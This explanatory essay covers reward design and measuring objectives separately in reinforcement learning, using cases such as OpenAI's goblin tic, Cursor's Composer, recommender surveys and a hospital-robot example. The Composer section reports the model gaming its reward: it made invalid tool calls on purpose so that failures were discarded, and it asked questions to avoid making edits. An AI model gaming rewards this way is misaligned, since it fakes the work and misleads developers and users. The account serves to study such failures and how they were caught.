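OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. "Goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, but it was still rare enough that nobody was especially alarmed.

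Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke down its traffic by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training problems that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

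The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet the habit spread to answers without it. OpenAI thinks training carried the style over, and reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so it added an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures.

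This mechanism differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the goblins did not use up anything of value. The reward favored a feature that nobody had meant to reward. But the delay illustrates their condition about speed. The first complaints came in November and the repair came in March, and by then a new model had begun to learn from the faulty data.

### Composer and the safety of doing nothing

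Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, revises its models much faster. It started with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

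$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. The actual reward is more complicated, but training of this kind produced a model that made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions. It turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

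During training, Composer soon began exploiting gaps in the reward. The model calls tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor used to discard any training example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to make an invalid call on purpose, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

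The other gap was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and the model began to ask the user clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking is often the right thing to do, so a single conversation would not have looked suspicious. But nothing in the reward made the model start editing again, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that share, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

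The simplified reward for Tab shows why both tricks raised the expected reward. An attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, while doing nothing earns 0. This is a sensible design for a feature that should stay out of the way. But a coding agent needs some penalty for avoiding edits, and Cursor's engineers discovered this only when the agent began making fewer of them.

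In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the method made the model's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent, and made responses 10.3 per cent faster. These figures measure the effect of the whole training process rather than of the two repairs.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely when a model trains on live use, but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when they do not get what they want. Each attempt then works like a bug report. The claim is reasonable for a broken tool call, which annoys a programmer within minutes. It is weaker for harm that users do not see, such as a security flaw found a year later, and for faults that users like, as GPT-4o's users did, at least at first.

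Cursor also watches for unexpected behaviour before a model reaches users. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. The team adds more as problems appear. For example, the model at one point began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

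### Asking users of a recommender what they think

A more deliberate way to find a missing metric is to ask users. Most recommender systems learned from clicks and viewing time because those data are plentiful. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) at Google examined more than two million cases in which a user of a large, unnamed commercial platform consumed an item and then rated it from one to five in a survey. Higher ratings tended to go with finishing more of the item, but people who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings, so viewing time could not stand in for satisfaction.

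The survey revealed the missing metric but didn't provide enough data to train on, because only about 2 per cent of people responded and asking about every item would have annoyed users. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict whether a user would have been satisfied, meaning a rating of four or five, and used its predictions in the reward. People were more likely to respond about items they had enjoyed, so the network could score well by always predicting satisfaction. The researchers gave unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight, which helped correct this.

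*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), a revised version of the work, reports that the researchers first combined the two signals by multiplying the engagement reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction. This reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule, which also set the reward to zero when the probability was below 0.75, worked better. Suppose a user would spend 30 minutes on one video with a 0.7 chance of being satisfied, and 10 minutes on another with a 0.9 chance. Multiplication alone gives the first video a reward of 21 and the second a reward of 9. The stricter rule reduces the first reward to 0 and leaves the second unchanged.

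The researchers tested the system on live users for over a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 per cent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent. Both measures depend on a separate model's predictions of satisfaction, so they could partly reflect errors that the two models share. However, the direct measures also improved. Five-star survey answers increased by 0.48 per cent and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 per cent, while users clicked "dislike" 1.11 per cent less often and dismissed 3.03 per cent fewer items. The new reward did not use likes, dislikes or dismissals, so they are a useful independent check. The changes are small, but the experiment altered only one of several components that proposed items to users.

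### What complaints, monitoring and surveys can find

| Case | What the owners lacked | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A launch test for sycophancy | User feedback and early use, after testers' doubts |
| Goblins | A check on what the style reward favoured | Complaints and staff reports, then analysis of traffic |
| Composer's questions | A cost for avoiding edits | Monitoring of how often the model edited |
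| Recommender | A measure of satisfaction | Surveys |

Complaints require no preparation and can reveal an objective that nobody has thought of, but they come only from people who notice a problem, dislike it and know whom to tell. Monitoring can detect a change that no single user would report, as it did with Composer, but only if someone is already recording the right quantity. A survey reaches people who would never complain, but it covers only the questions asked and the people who reply.

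Developers can now use language models to search for unexpected problems on a larger scale. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which AI judges read past conversations, look for places where the user's mood worsened, and assess whether the model caused it. Conversations where the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the model wrote one that deleted whole rows without asking first or making a backup. In another, the model ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a judge that looked at single replies would have missed the pattern.

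OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to examine, and does not train the model to improve it. Rewarding the model for keeping users happy could bring back the fault that the company found in GPT-4o. A search for unhappy users is also likely to miss flattery, since flattery tends to improve people's mood. Sheahan describes one discovery as lucky. The model had helped someone write messages asking another person for gift cards, which may have been a scam, and the system flagged the conversation only because the messages themselves sounded distressed. The potential victim was not a user, so they could not appear in the data.

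Patients in the hospital corridor are in the same position. Nurses who order deliveries can complain about a late sample, and the robots' logs will show the delay, but a patient who has to step aside quickly may not know which department runs the robots. A trial may not reveal the danger either, because even 1,000 shifts of Fast have about a 37 per cent chance of passing without a serious collision. The engineers would do better to ask patients directly, and to record how close the robots come to people before anyone is hurt.

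### Keeping a record of the reward

When the owners add a missing metric, they need to record why. Otherwise a later team may weaken it by accident, as OpenAI did with its primary signal. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, and the developers revise it for as long as the system runs. Existing documentation, such as model cards, mostly describes a model or dataset at one moment.

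The report has six sections, which cover the system's basic details, the intent behind the reward, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Developers have to explain how they measure each reward component and, if they combined several, how they chose the scaling. They also list known cases of reward hacking in the same field and explain how their system avoids them.

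The section on intent separates performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics are part of the reward, or designers use them to tune the system. Oversight metrics are left out of the reward, but someone still has to monitor them, and the report must explain why they were left out. The hospital could list deliveries and energy as performance metrics, and injuries, noise at night and complaints from each ward as oversight metrics. Writing down a reason for leaving injuries out of the reward might be enough to make the engineers reconsider.

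The maintenance section sets a date for the next review and lists events that require an earlier one. For the hospital, these might include any injury or a sudden rise in complaints from one ward. The section also contains a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other documentation. Each entry records what the developers changed, when, and what they had learned that prompted the change. Cursor's entry for the editing problem would give the fall in edits as the reason for the new reward, so an engineer who later wanted to simplify the reward would know what to check.

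Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve with users' feedback. In the report, they ask which metrics Meta uses to judge the chatbot, how often it will retrain it, what kind of output would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its operation. They also prepared examples for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The examples show that developers can write such reports for very different systems, but don't test whether doing so leads to better decisions.

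Such a record might have helped in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information about them. A Reward Report would have required an entry for the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and a list of known failures to check against. Staff had already discussed sycophancy as a risk, so they could have listed it. They would still have needed a test for it and someone willing to delay the launch if the model failed it.

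An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposes that Reward Reports eventually form part of a certification process for deploying reinforcement learning in particular fields. Regulators could then compare a system's behaviour with what its developers expected when they wrote the reward.

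## What is gained by measuring each objective separately?

A change to a policy can leave the total return unchanged while making one objective much worse. Suppose the hospital's engineers update Fast so that a robot makes 110 deliveries per shift instead of 100 and uses 30 units of energy instead of 20. The return was 100 − 20 = 80 and is now 110 − 30 = 80. An engineer who watches only the return would not notice that energy use has risen by half.

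### Vector returns and violation counts

In their 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest keeping a separate sum for each reward component. If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ components, the vector return of a policy $\pi$ over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$J^{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_1(s_t,a_t),\ \dots,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_K(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The robots have two components, so the update moves their vector return from (100, −20) to (110, −30). The agent can still train on the total, because the vector is for the people who judge the result.

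With separate measurements, the engineers can rescore both versions without running another shift if the hospital changes how it weighs energy against deliveries. If it decides that a unit of energy should cancel 1.2 deliveries, the old version scores 76 and the new one 74. The engineers couldn't calculate these scores from the original totals alone, which were 80 for both versions. The measurements don't settle whether the update is an improvement, because that depends on the weight the hospital chooses.

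Safety constraints get the same treatment. A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect, as opposed to something the reward pays for. Let $c_j$ be 1 at any step that breaks constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise. The violation counts are then

$$J^{\text{safety}}(\pi) = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_1(s_t,a_t),\ \dots,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_K(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

where $K$ is now the number of constraints. Earlier work had added all violations into one number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call that a good global summary, but they want the individual counts as well, both during training and once the system is running. Suppose a robot drives too fast near patients twice a shift and blocks a doorway ten times. After an update it does each six times. The total is 12 in both cases, but the hospital would probably not think the two versions equally safe.

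### Raising the weight on safety

The 2020 follow-up shows why the separate counts are useful. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of two rewards,

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c,$$

where $r_b$ is the reward for the task and $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step. They used four simulated bodies, each with its own constraints.

| Task | What the constraints limit |
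|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart | Cart position, cart acceleration, speed of the pole when nearly balanced |
| Make a two-legged walker walk | Joint angles, joint speeds, dangerous falls, leaning of the torso |
| Make a four-legged robot walk | Joint angles, joint speeds, tipping over, force on the feet |
| Make a humanoid walk | Joint angles, joint speeds, tipping over, force on the head and torso, force on the feet |

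They set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They fixed a separate setting, which controls how strict the limits are, at 0.5. It ranges from 1 for the basic version down to 0, where the task is probably impossible. They trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on each task. D4PG learns to estimate the return of an action and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. DMPO gives more weight to promising actions and then trains the policy to imitate them. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds, and the results are averages over the last 100 episodes.

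As $\alpha$ rose, the agents quickly began to take the constraints into account, but with too much weight on the constraints, task performance fell quickly. Some of that drop was inevitable, since task performance does not affect the reward at $\alpha = 1$. The paper plots the violations of each constraint separately but describes only the general pattern in words, so it is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

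The separate plots matter because $r_c$ is a total over all the constraints. A humanoid that respects four of its five limits earns the same $r_c$ whichever one it breaks, so even a reward vector with one entry for the task and one for safety could hide which limit the agent keeps breaking. The timing of violations can also matter. In another experiment with the same bodies, where the agents ignored the constraints, violations were more frequent at some points in an episode, such as while the cart was swinging back and forth.

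Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture a naive way to handle safety. Their 2020 result comes from simulated bodies, and the violations were mostly everyday events such as a joint moving too fast. The experiment provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. Over its 500 episodes (five seeds of 100 each), a policy as dangerous as Fast would cause an average of 0.5 serious collisions.

### Logging the components

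To calculate any of this, the system has to record each component at every step. The 2020 software can return a list of true-or-false values, one per constraint, along with the agent's other observations. On a live system, the components may arrive at different times. *Horizon* (2018), which describes Facebook's platform for applied reinforcement learning, says that hours or days could pass before a team knew the reward for a decision. Teams typically gave each record a unique key so that they could attach the reward later. A hospital robot would record its energy use immediately, while a complaint from a ward might reach the engineers the next day.

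Facebook's teams also logged the probability with which the policy had chosen each action. Off-policy evaluation uses those probabilities to estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone runs it.

### Estimating each component before launch

The simplest version, importance sampling, reweights old decisions. An action that the new policy would take more often than the old one counts for more. For single decisions, the estimate for component $j$ is

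$$\hat{V}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_{ij},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one and $r_{ij}$ is the logged value of component $j$ for decision $i$. The weights are the same for every component, so the engineers can estimate a new metric from the same data if they logged it.

Suppose the old policy sends robots down a crowded corridor on half their trips, and the new one would do so on 90 per cent. A logged trip through the crowd then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and a trip by the quieter route counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. If the crowded route takes 3 minutes with 4 near misses per 100 trips, and the quiet one takes 5 minutes with 1 near miss, the estimates are:

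| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per trip | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Near misses per 100 trips | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The hospital learns that the new policy would be 20 per cent faster but have about 50 per cent more near misses, without having to test it in corridors with patients.

The weights can become very large over a long episode because each decision multiplies them. Choosing the crowded corridor ten times in a row gives a weight of $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, so a few shifts can dominate the estimate. The alternative is to use a model trained to predict the reward, which gives steadier estimates but carries the model's errors into them. Doubly robust estimators start from the model's predictions and use the reweighted logs to correct its errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended this idea from single decisions to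 sequences. *IMO³* (2022) adapts all three approaches to several objectives by treating the reward as a vector.

Facebook's platform automatically ran six estimators of a new policy's total reward during training. On one real dataset, they predicted that the new policy would collect about 1.5 to 1.8 times the total reward of the old one. Such a ratio helps screen out bad policies, but it doesn't show which objective improved. Facebook's policy for push notifications, for example, received rewards for people's activity and a penalty for each notification it sent, so a higher total could mean more activity or fewer notifications.

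Tracking more components may not require much more data. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) finds that when an algorithm can choose how to collect data, the amount it needs depends on the hardest combination of policy and reward, not on the sum over all combinations. For the robots, the hardest component would be collisions, which may not appear in old logs.

Engineers can also build the separate estimates into training. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) present a method that learns from old logs and aims, with high probability, to do at least as well as the old policy on every objective. They tested it on a simulated grid and on hospital data about treating sepsis. A rule against any loss would block the update that uses 50 per cent more energy. But it would also stop the hospital from replacing Fast with Careful, which makes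 12 fewer deliveries, so the rule can keep a dangerous policy in use when a safer one is available.

### Comparing policies on many objectives

With two objectives, engineers can plot each policy as a point and look for the Pareto-optimal ones, where any improvement on one objective means a loss on the other. With three objectives, the Pareto-optimal points form a surface. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that such plots do not scale well beyond three.

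Part of the problem is that the number of policies needed to show the trade-offs grows exponentially with the number of objectives, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) calculates. If ten points describe the trade-off between two objectives, the same level of detail takes 100 for three objectives and 10,000 for five. Plotting the objectives two at a time doesn't solve this. Ten objectives need 45 plots, by the formula in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), and the plots can mislead. For example, suppose one policy scores (2, 2, 2) and three rivals score (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3). In every two-way plot, one of the rivals beats the first policy on both axes, but no rival beats it on all three objectives.

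*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023) surveys the alternatives. Bar charts and spider charts work for a few policies. A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across them. Other methods reduce many objectives to two or three dimensions, but they cannot preserve exact distances between policies. Engineers can also merge objectives that hardly conflict, or score a set of policies by its hypervolume. This measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the set matches or beats. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) calculates hypervolume from separate estimates for each objective.

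A release decision is usually simpler because only one replacement has to be compared with the current version. It is often enough to list the difference in each metric and set a limit on how far each one may fall.

### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run online experiments call such metrics guardrails. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an Airbnb team that tried hiding the house rules at checkout. Bookings went up, but review ratings, one of the guardrails, went down.

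*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses to recommend whether to release a change. At least one success metric must improve, and the experiment must show that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than an agreed margin. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case music merely replaces podcasts. The rule also includes tests for whether any metric has got worse and whether the experiment itself is faulty.

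A change passes the guardrail test only if there are enough data to rule out a large loss, whereas a search for evidence of harm will find nothing if the experiment is too small. If the hospital made deliveries the success metric and allowed energy use to rise by 2 units, the update to Fast would fail by a wide margin. If near misses were the success metric instead, Careful would pass as long as the hospital allowed a suitable drop in deliveries.

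A guardrail metric works only if teams use it. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen. Spotify attaches the required guardrails to the screen itself so that no team can skip them by accident. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender system in which AI agents propose, write and test changes. The system blocks changes that severely harm a guardrail metric, sends those that cause moderate harm to human review, and uses some metrics only for monitoring.

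### Missing metrics, false alarms and disputes

Measuring objectives separately cannot reveal an objective that nobody measures. The robots' vector return is (100, −20) for Fast and (88, −10) for Careful, with no entry for collisions. Similarly, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. Separate tracking makes the omission easier to repair, because the engineers can add a third entry, 0.001 collisions per shift for Fast and 0.00001 for Careful, without first deciding how many deliveries an injury is worth. Each entry is still an average, though, and needs a breakdown by ward.

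Each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that eight unrelated tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have a $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34 per cent, chance of at least one. Extra success metrics give a useless change more chances to look good, so each needs a stricter test. Extra guardrails don't help a useless change pass, but they can block a good one. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four unrelated guardrails, it has only a 41 per cent chance of passing all four. Raising the chance for each guardrail to 95 per cent raises the overall chance to 81 per cent, but requires a larger experiment.

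These figures are close to those seen in practice. In 1,296 experiments at Spotify, Schultzberg found a median of four guardrails per experiment, and the metrics within an experiment were almost uncorrelated. At Airbnb, guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review, according to InfoQ (2021). Some of the other 20 or so may have had real losses that reviewers accepted for a gain elsewhere, so they were not necessarily false alarms.

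The recommender system in *AgentX* reduces false alarms by combining several business objectives into one weighted score, so that a dip in a single metric does not automatically block a change. This loses some of the benefit of separate tracking, because a rise in one metric can again hide a fall in another. That trade-off may be reasonable for revenue and viewing time, but for injuries the hospital should accept more false alarms, because a delayed update does much less harm than a broken hip.

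Somebody also has to set the margins. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) recommends a central board that declares how much expected loss the organisation will accept in exchange for faster releases. It warns against adding up losses on different guardrails without explicit weights, and against letting teams skew the result in their favour by understating their uncertainty. The margins need monitoring over time, because ten releases that each reduce a metric by 1 per cent lower it by almost 10 per cent in total. One overall score would avoid these negotiations, but Schultzberg and colleagues say that designing one takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that a large company may be too diverse for a single score. At the hospital, a nurse might be willing to spend 10 more units of energy to get 10 more deliveries, while the manager who pays for the batteries might refuse.

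## When can one number stand for several objectives?

People can compare two policies one metric at a time and argue about the result, but standard training needs a single score to maximize. Someone therefore has to combine the vector return into one number, usually with a weighted sum. A weighted sum loses nothing for some goals, but for others no choice of weights gives the right answer.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

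A scalar reward is a reward that consists of one number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising such a reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities that people associate with intelligence. In one example, an agent receives 1 for each round pebble it collects, and to collect more it may have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. The paper says much less about combining objectives. In a single sentence, Silver and colleagues state that one number can express a weighted mix of several goals, various trade-offs across time, and either a taste for risk or an aversion to it. The paper treats multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also solve.

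Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley replied in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. They agree that weights can combine objectives, but point out that the best compromise may be a policy that no set of weights selects. They also argue that the multi-objective problem, not the scalar one, is the general case, because a single number is a list with one entry, so a method that works for lists of rewards also works for scalars. They recall that Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had already told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

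Some objections to scalar rewards are practical. If the hospital changes its weights, an agent trained only on the total has to learn a new policy from the new reward. The total also does little to explain an agent's choices. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, imagine a robot that breaks a vase. Its engineers ask why it did not swerve, and learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. Separate estimates could have shown them that swerving raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 per cent, and let them decide whether that was a good reason not to swerve. However, Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that learning from several rewards generally takes more computation and that the algorithms for it are less mature.

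These are reasons to prefer one method over another. Whether a scalar reward can express a goal at all is a mathematical question, which a small example partly answers.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the hospital's robots also collect urgent blood samples from two wards, North and South. The vector return counts the samples from each ward that reach the laboratory in time during a shift. The engineers have three policies for this job:

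| Policy | Samples from North | Samples from South |
|---|---|---|
| North only | 10 | 0 |
| South only | 0 | 10 |
| Shared | 4 | 4 |

Shared delivers fewer samples in total because the robot spends part of the shift travelling between the wards.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$, then $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when

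$$J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi') \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad J_i(\pi) > J_i(\pi') \text{ for some } i.$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one to another makes at least one ward worse off. Pareto-optimality rules out dominated policies, but choosing among the rest requires a utility function, which turns the vector return into one score.

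If the hospital cares about whichever ward gets the worse service, its utility function is the smaller of the two numbers. North only and South only each score 0, and Shared scores 4, so Shared is best.

Now suppose the engineers use a weighted sum instead, with weight $w$ on North and $1-w$ on South. The three policies score

$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 .$$

Whatever $w$ is, at least one of the first two scores is 5 or more, so the sum never selects Shared. Engineers who raise $w$ from 0 to 1 will see the robots serve only South until $w$ reaches 0.5, and only North after that. They might reasonably conclude that no policy can serve both wards.

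On a graph with one axis for each ward, the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), and Shared lies below it. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the plotted policies, called their convex hull. If Shared delivered six samples from each ward, it would lie beyond the line, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. So whether a weighted sum works can depend on which policies are available as well as on what the hospital wants.

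A weighted sum is the right utility function when each extra unit of an objective is always worth the same. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods that a company buys and sells on an open market, where the weights are the prices. Energy may be like this for the hospital, which pays the same for the hundredth unit as for the first. Blood samples are different, because the first few from a neglected ward matter more than a few extra from a ward that is already served well.

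An acceptable result from a scalar reward doesn't show that the reward was a good choice. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a scalar reward, with acceptable results. The second tested several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first study's.

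### The average over many shifts, or each shift?

The hospital may be able to do better than Shared. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start of each shift and then follows North only or South only. Over many shifts, it delivers an average of five samples per shift from each ward, which is better for both wards than Shared's four, but on any given shift it delivers none from one of them.

Whether the coin is an improvement depends on when the hospital applies its utility function. It can average the vector returns first and then calculate the utility of the average, a criterion known as scalarised expected returns (SER). Or it can calculate the utility of each shift and then average the results, which is known as expected scalarised returns (ESR). If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector return of one episode and $u$ is the utility function, the two criteria are

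$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

The table applies both to the wards, assuming that each of the original policies gets the same result on every shift.

| Policy | Average vector return | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| South only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
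| Shared | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The two criteria always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can disagree only when the function is non-linear.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, an early arrival on one day can make up for a late one on another, so the utility of the average is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day has to be judged separately. The single outcome also matters to a patient who will have a treatment only once, because good results for other patients don't make up for a bad one. For the hospital, the choice depends on how urgent the samples are. If a sample can wait until tomorrow, the coin is a good solution, and alternating between the wards would be better still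 because it avoids a long run of bad luck. Here the samples are urgent, so Shared is the better policy.

Even when a weighted sum can't express the goal, it can find policies to mix at random, as the coin does. Hayes and colleagues report that, when an owner judges policies by their average vector return and allows random choices, mixtures of policies found with weighted sums are enough to do at least as well as any other policy. With equal weights, however, North only, South only and the coin all score 5, so training does not favor the coin and someone has to add it afterwards. Randomness is also not always acceptable. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and people living below a dam would probably object to a policy with some chance of draining the reservoir.

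The choice of criterion also affects what the hospital has to record. Engineers can calculate the utility of the average from the average vector return alone, but for the average utility they need the vector return of every shift, since an average of (5, 5) could come from balanced shifts or from a coin flip that decides which objective each shift favors.

### What a scalar reward assumes about a goal

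In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly which goals fit the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising expected total reward is enough to express any goal. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience. Standard algorithms rely on this property to evaluate a situation without knowing how the agent got there.

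Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are full records of what the agent observed and did. The preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A person prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, they always prefer the histories it tends to produce. The reward may have a discount factor that varies from step to step. Under these assumptions, Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

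| Axiom | What it requires | A hospital that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, a preference or indifference | It cannot compare quiet nights with faster tests |
| Transitivity | No circular preferences | It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | A preference between A and B survives when each becomes one branch of the same gamble | It prefers the coin to both of the policies that the coin chooses between |
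| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | It refuses any added risk of injury, however small, for any number of deliveries |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same experience to the start of two histories only rescales the difference between them | It values a trip to South more if the robot has already been to North |

The proof shows that a goal satisfies the axioms exactly when a Markov reward can express it, so anyone who thinks a reasonable goal can break an axiom must also think that some reasonable goals have no Markov reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of goals whose values cannot be compared, which anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude. An owner who has no view on how to trade quiet against speed has such a goal, at least until somebody makes them choose.

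Two of the axioms explain what goes wrong in the blood sample example. A hospital that judges policies by the utility of the average violates independence. It is indifferent between North only and South only, which both score 0. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between South only and an even gamble on the two. But that gamble is the coin flip, which scores 5, so the hospital prefers it to South only.

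A hospital that applies its utility function to each shift satisfies the first four axioms, because it is maximising an expected utility. It breaks the fifth. In terms of utilities, the fifth axiom requires that for any first step $t$ and any two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ that could follow it,

$$u(t \cdot h_1) - u(t \cdot h_2) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(h_1) - u(h_2)\big],$$

where $t \cdot h_1$ means $t$ followed by $h_1$, and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount factor for that step. Let $t$ be a trip that delivers four samples from North. Let $h_1$ be a trip that delivers four from South, and $h_2$ another that delivers four from North. On its own, each of these later trips leaves one ward with nothing, so both have a utility of 0 and the right-hand side is 0. After the first trip, $h_1$ brings the totals to (4, 4), with a utility of 4, while $h_2$ brings them to (8, 0), with a utility of 0. The left-hand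 side is therefore 4, and no discount factor can make the two sides equal.

A scalar reward can still represent this goal if the reward has a memory. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough for a reward that pays, at each step, the change in the utility of the whole history so far:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The first trip to North then earns 0, a second trip to North also earns 0, and a trip to South after North earns 4. The rewards add up to the utility of the shift. Vamplew and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a program outside the agent tracks the total for each objective and gives no reward until the episode ends. That is simpler, but it gives the agent no feedback along the way.

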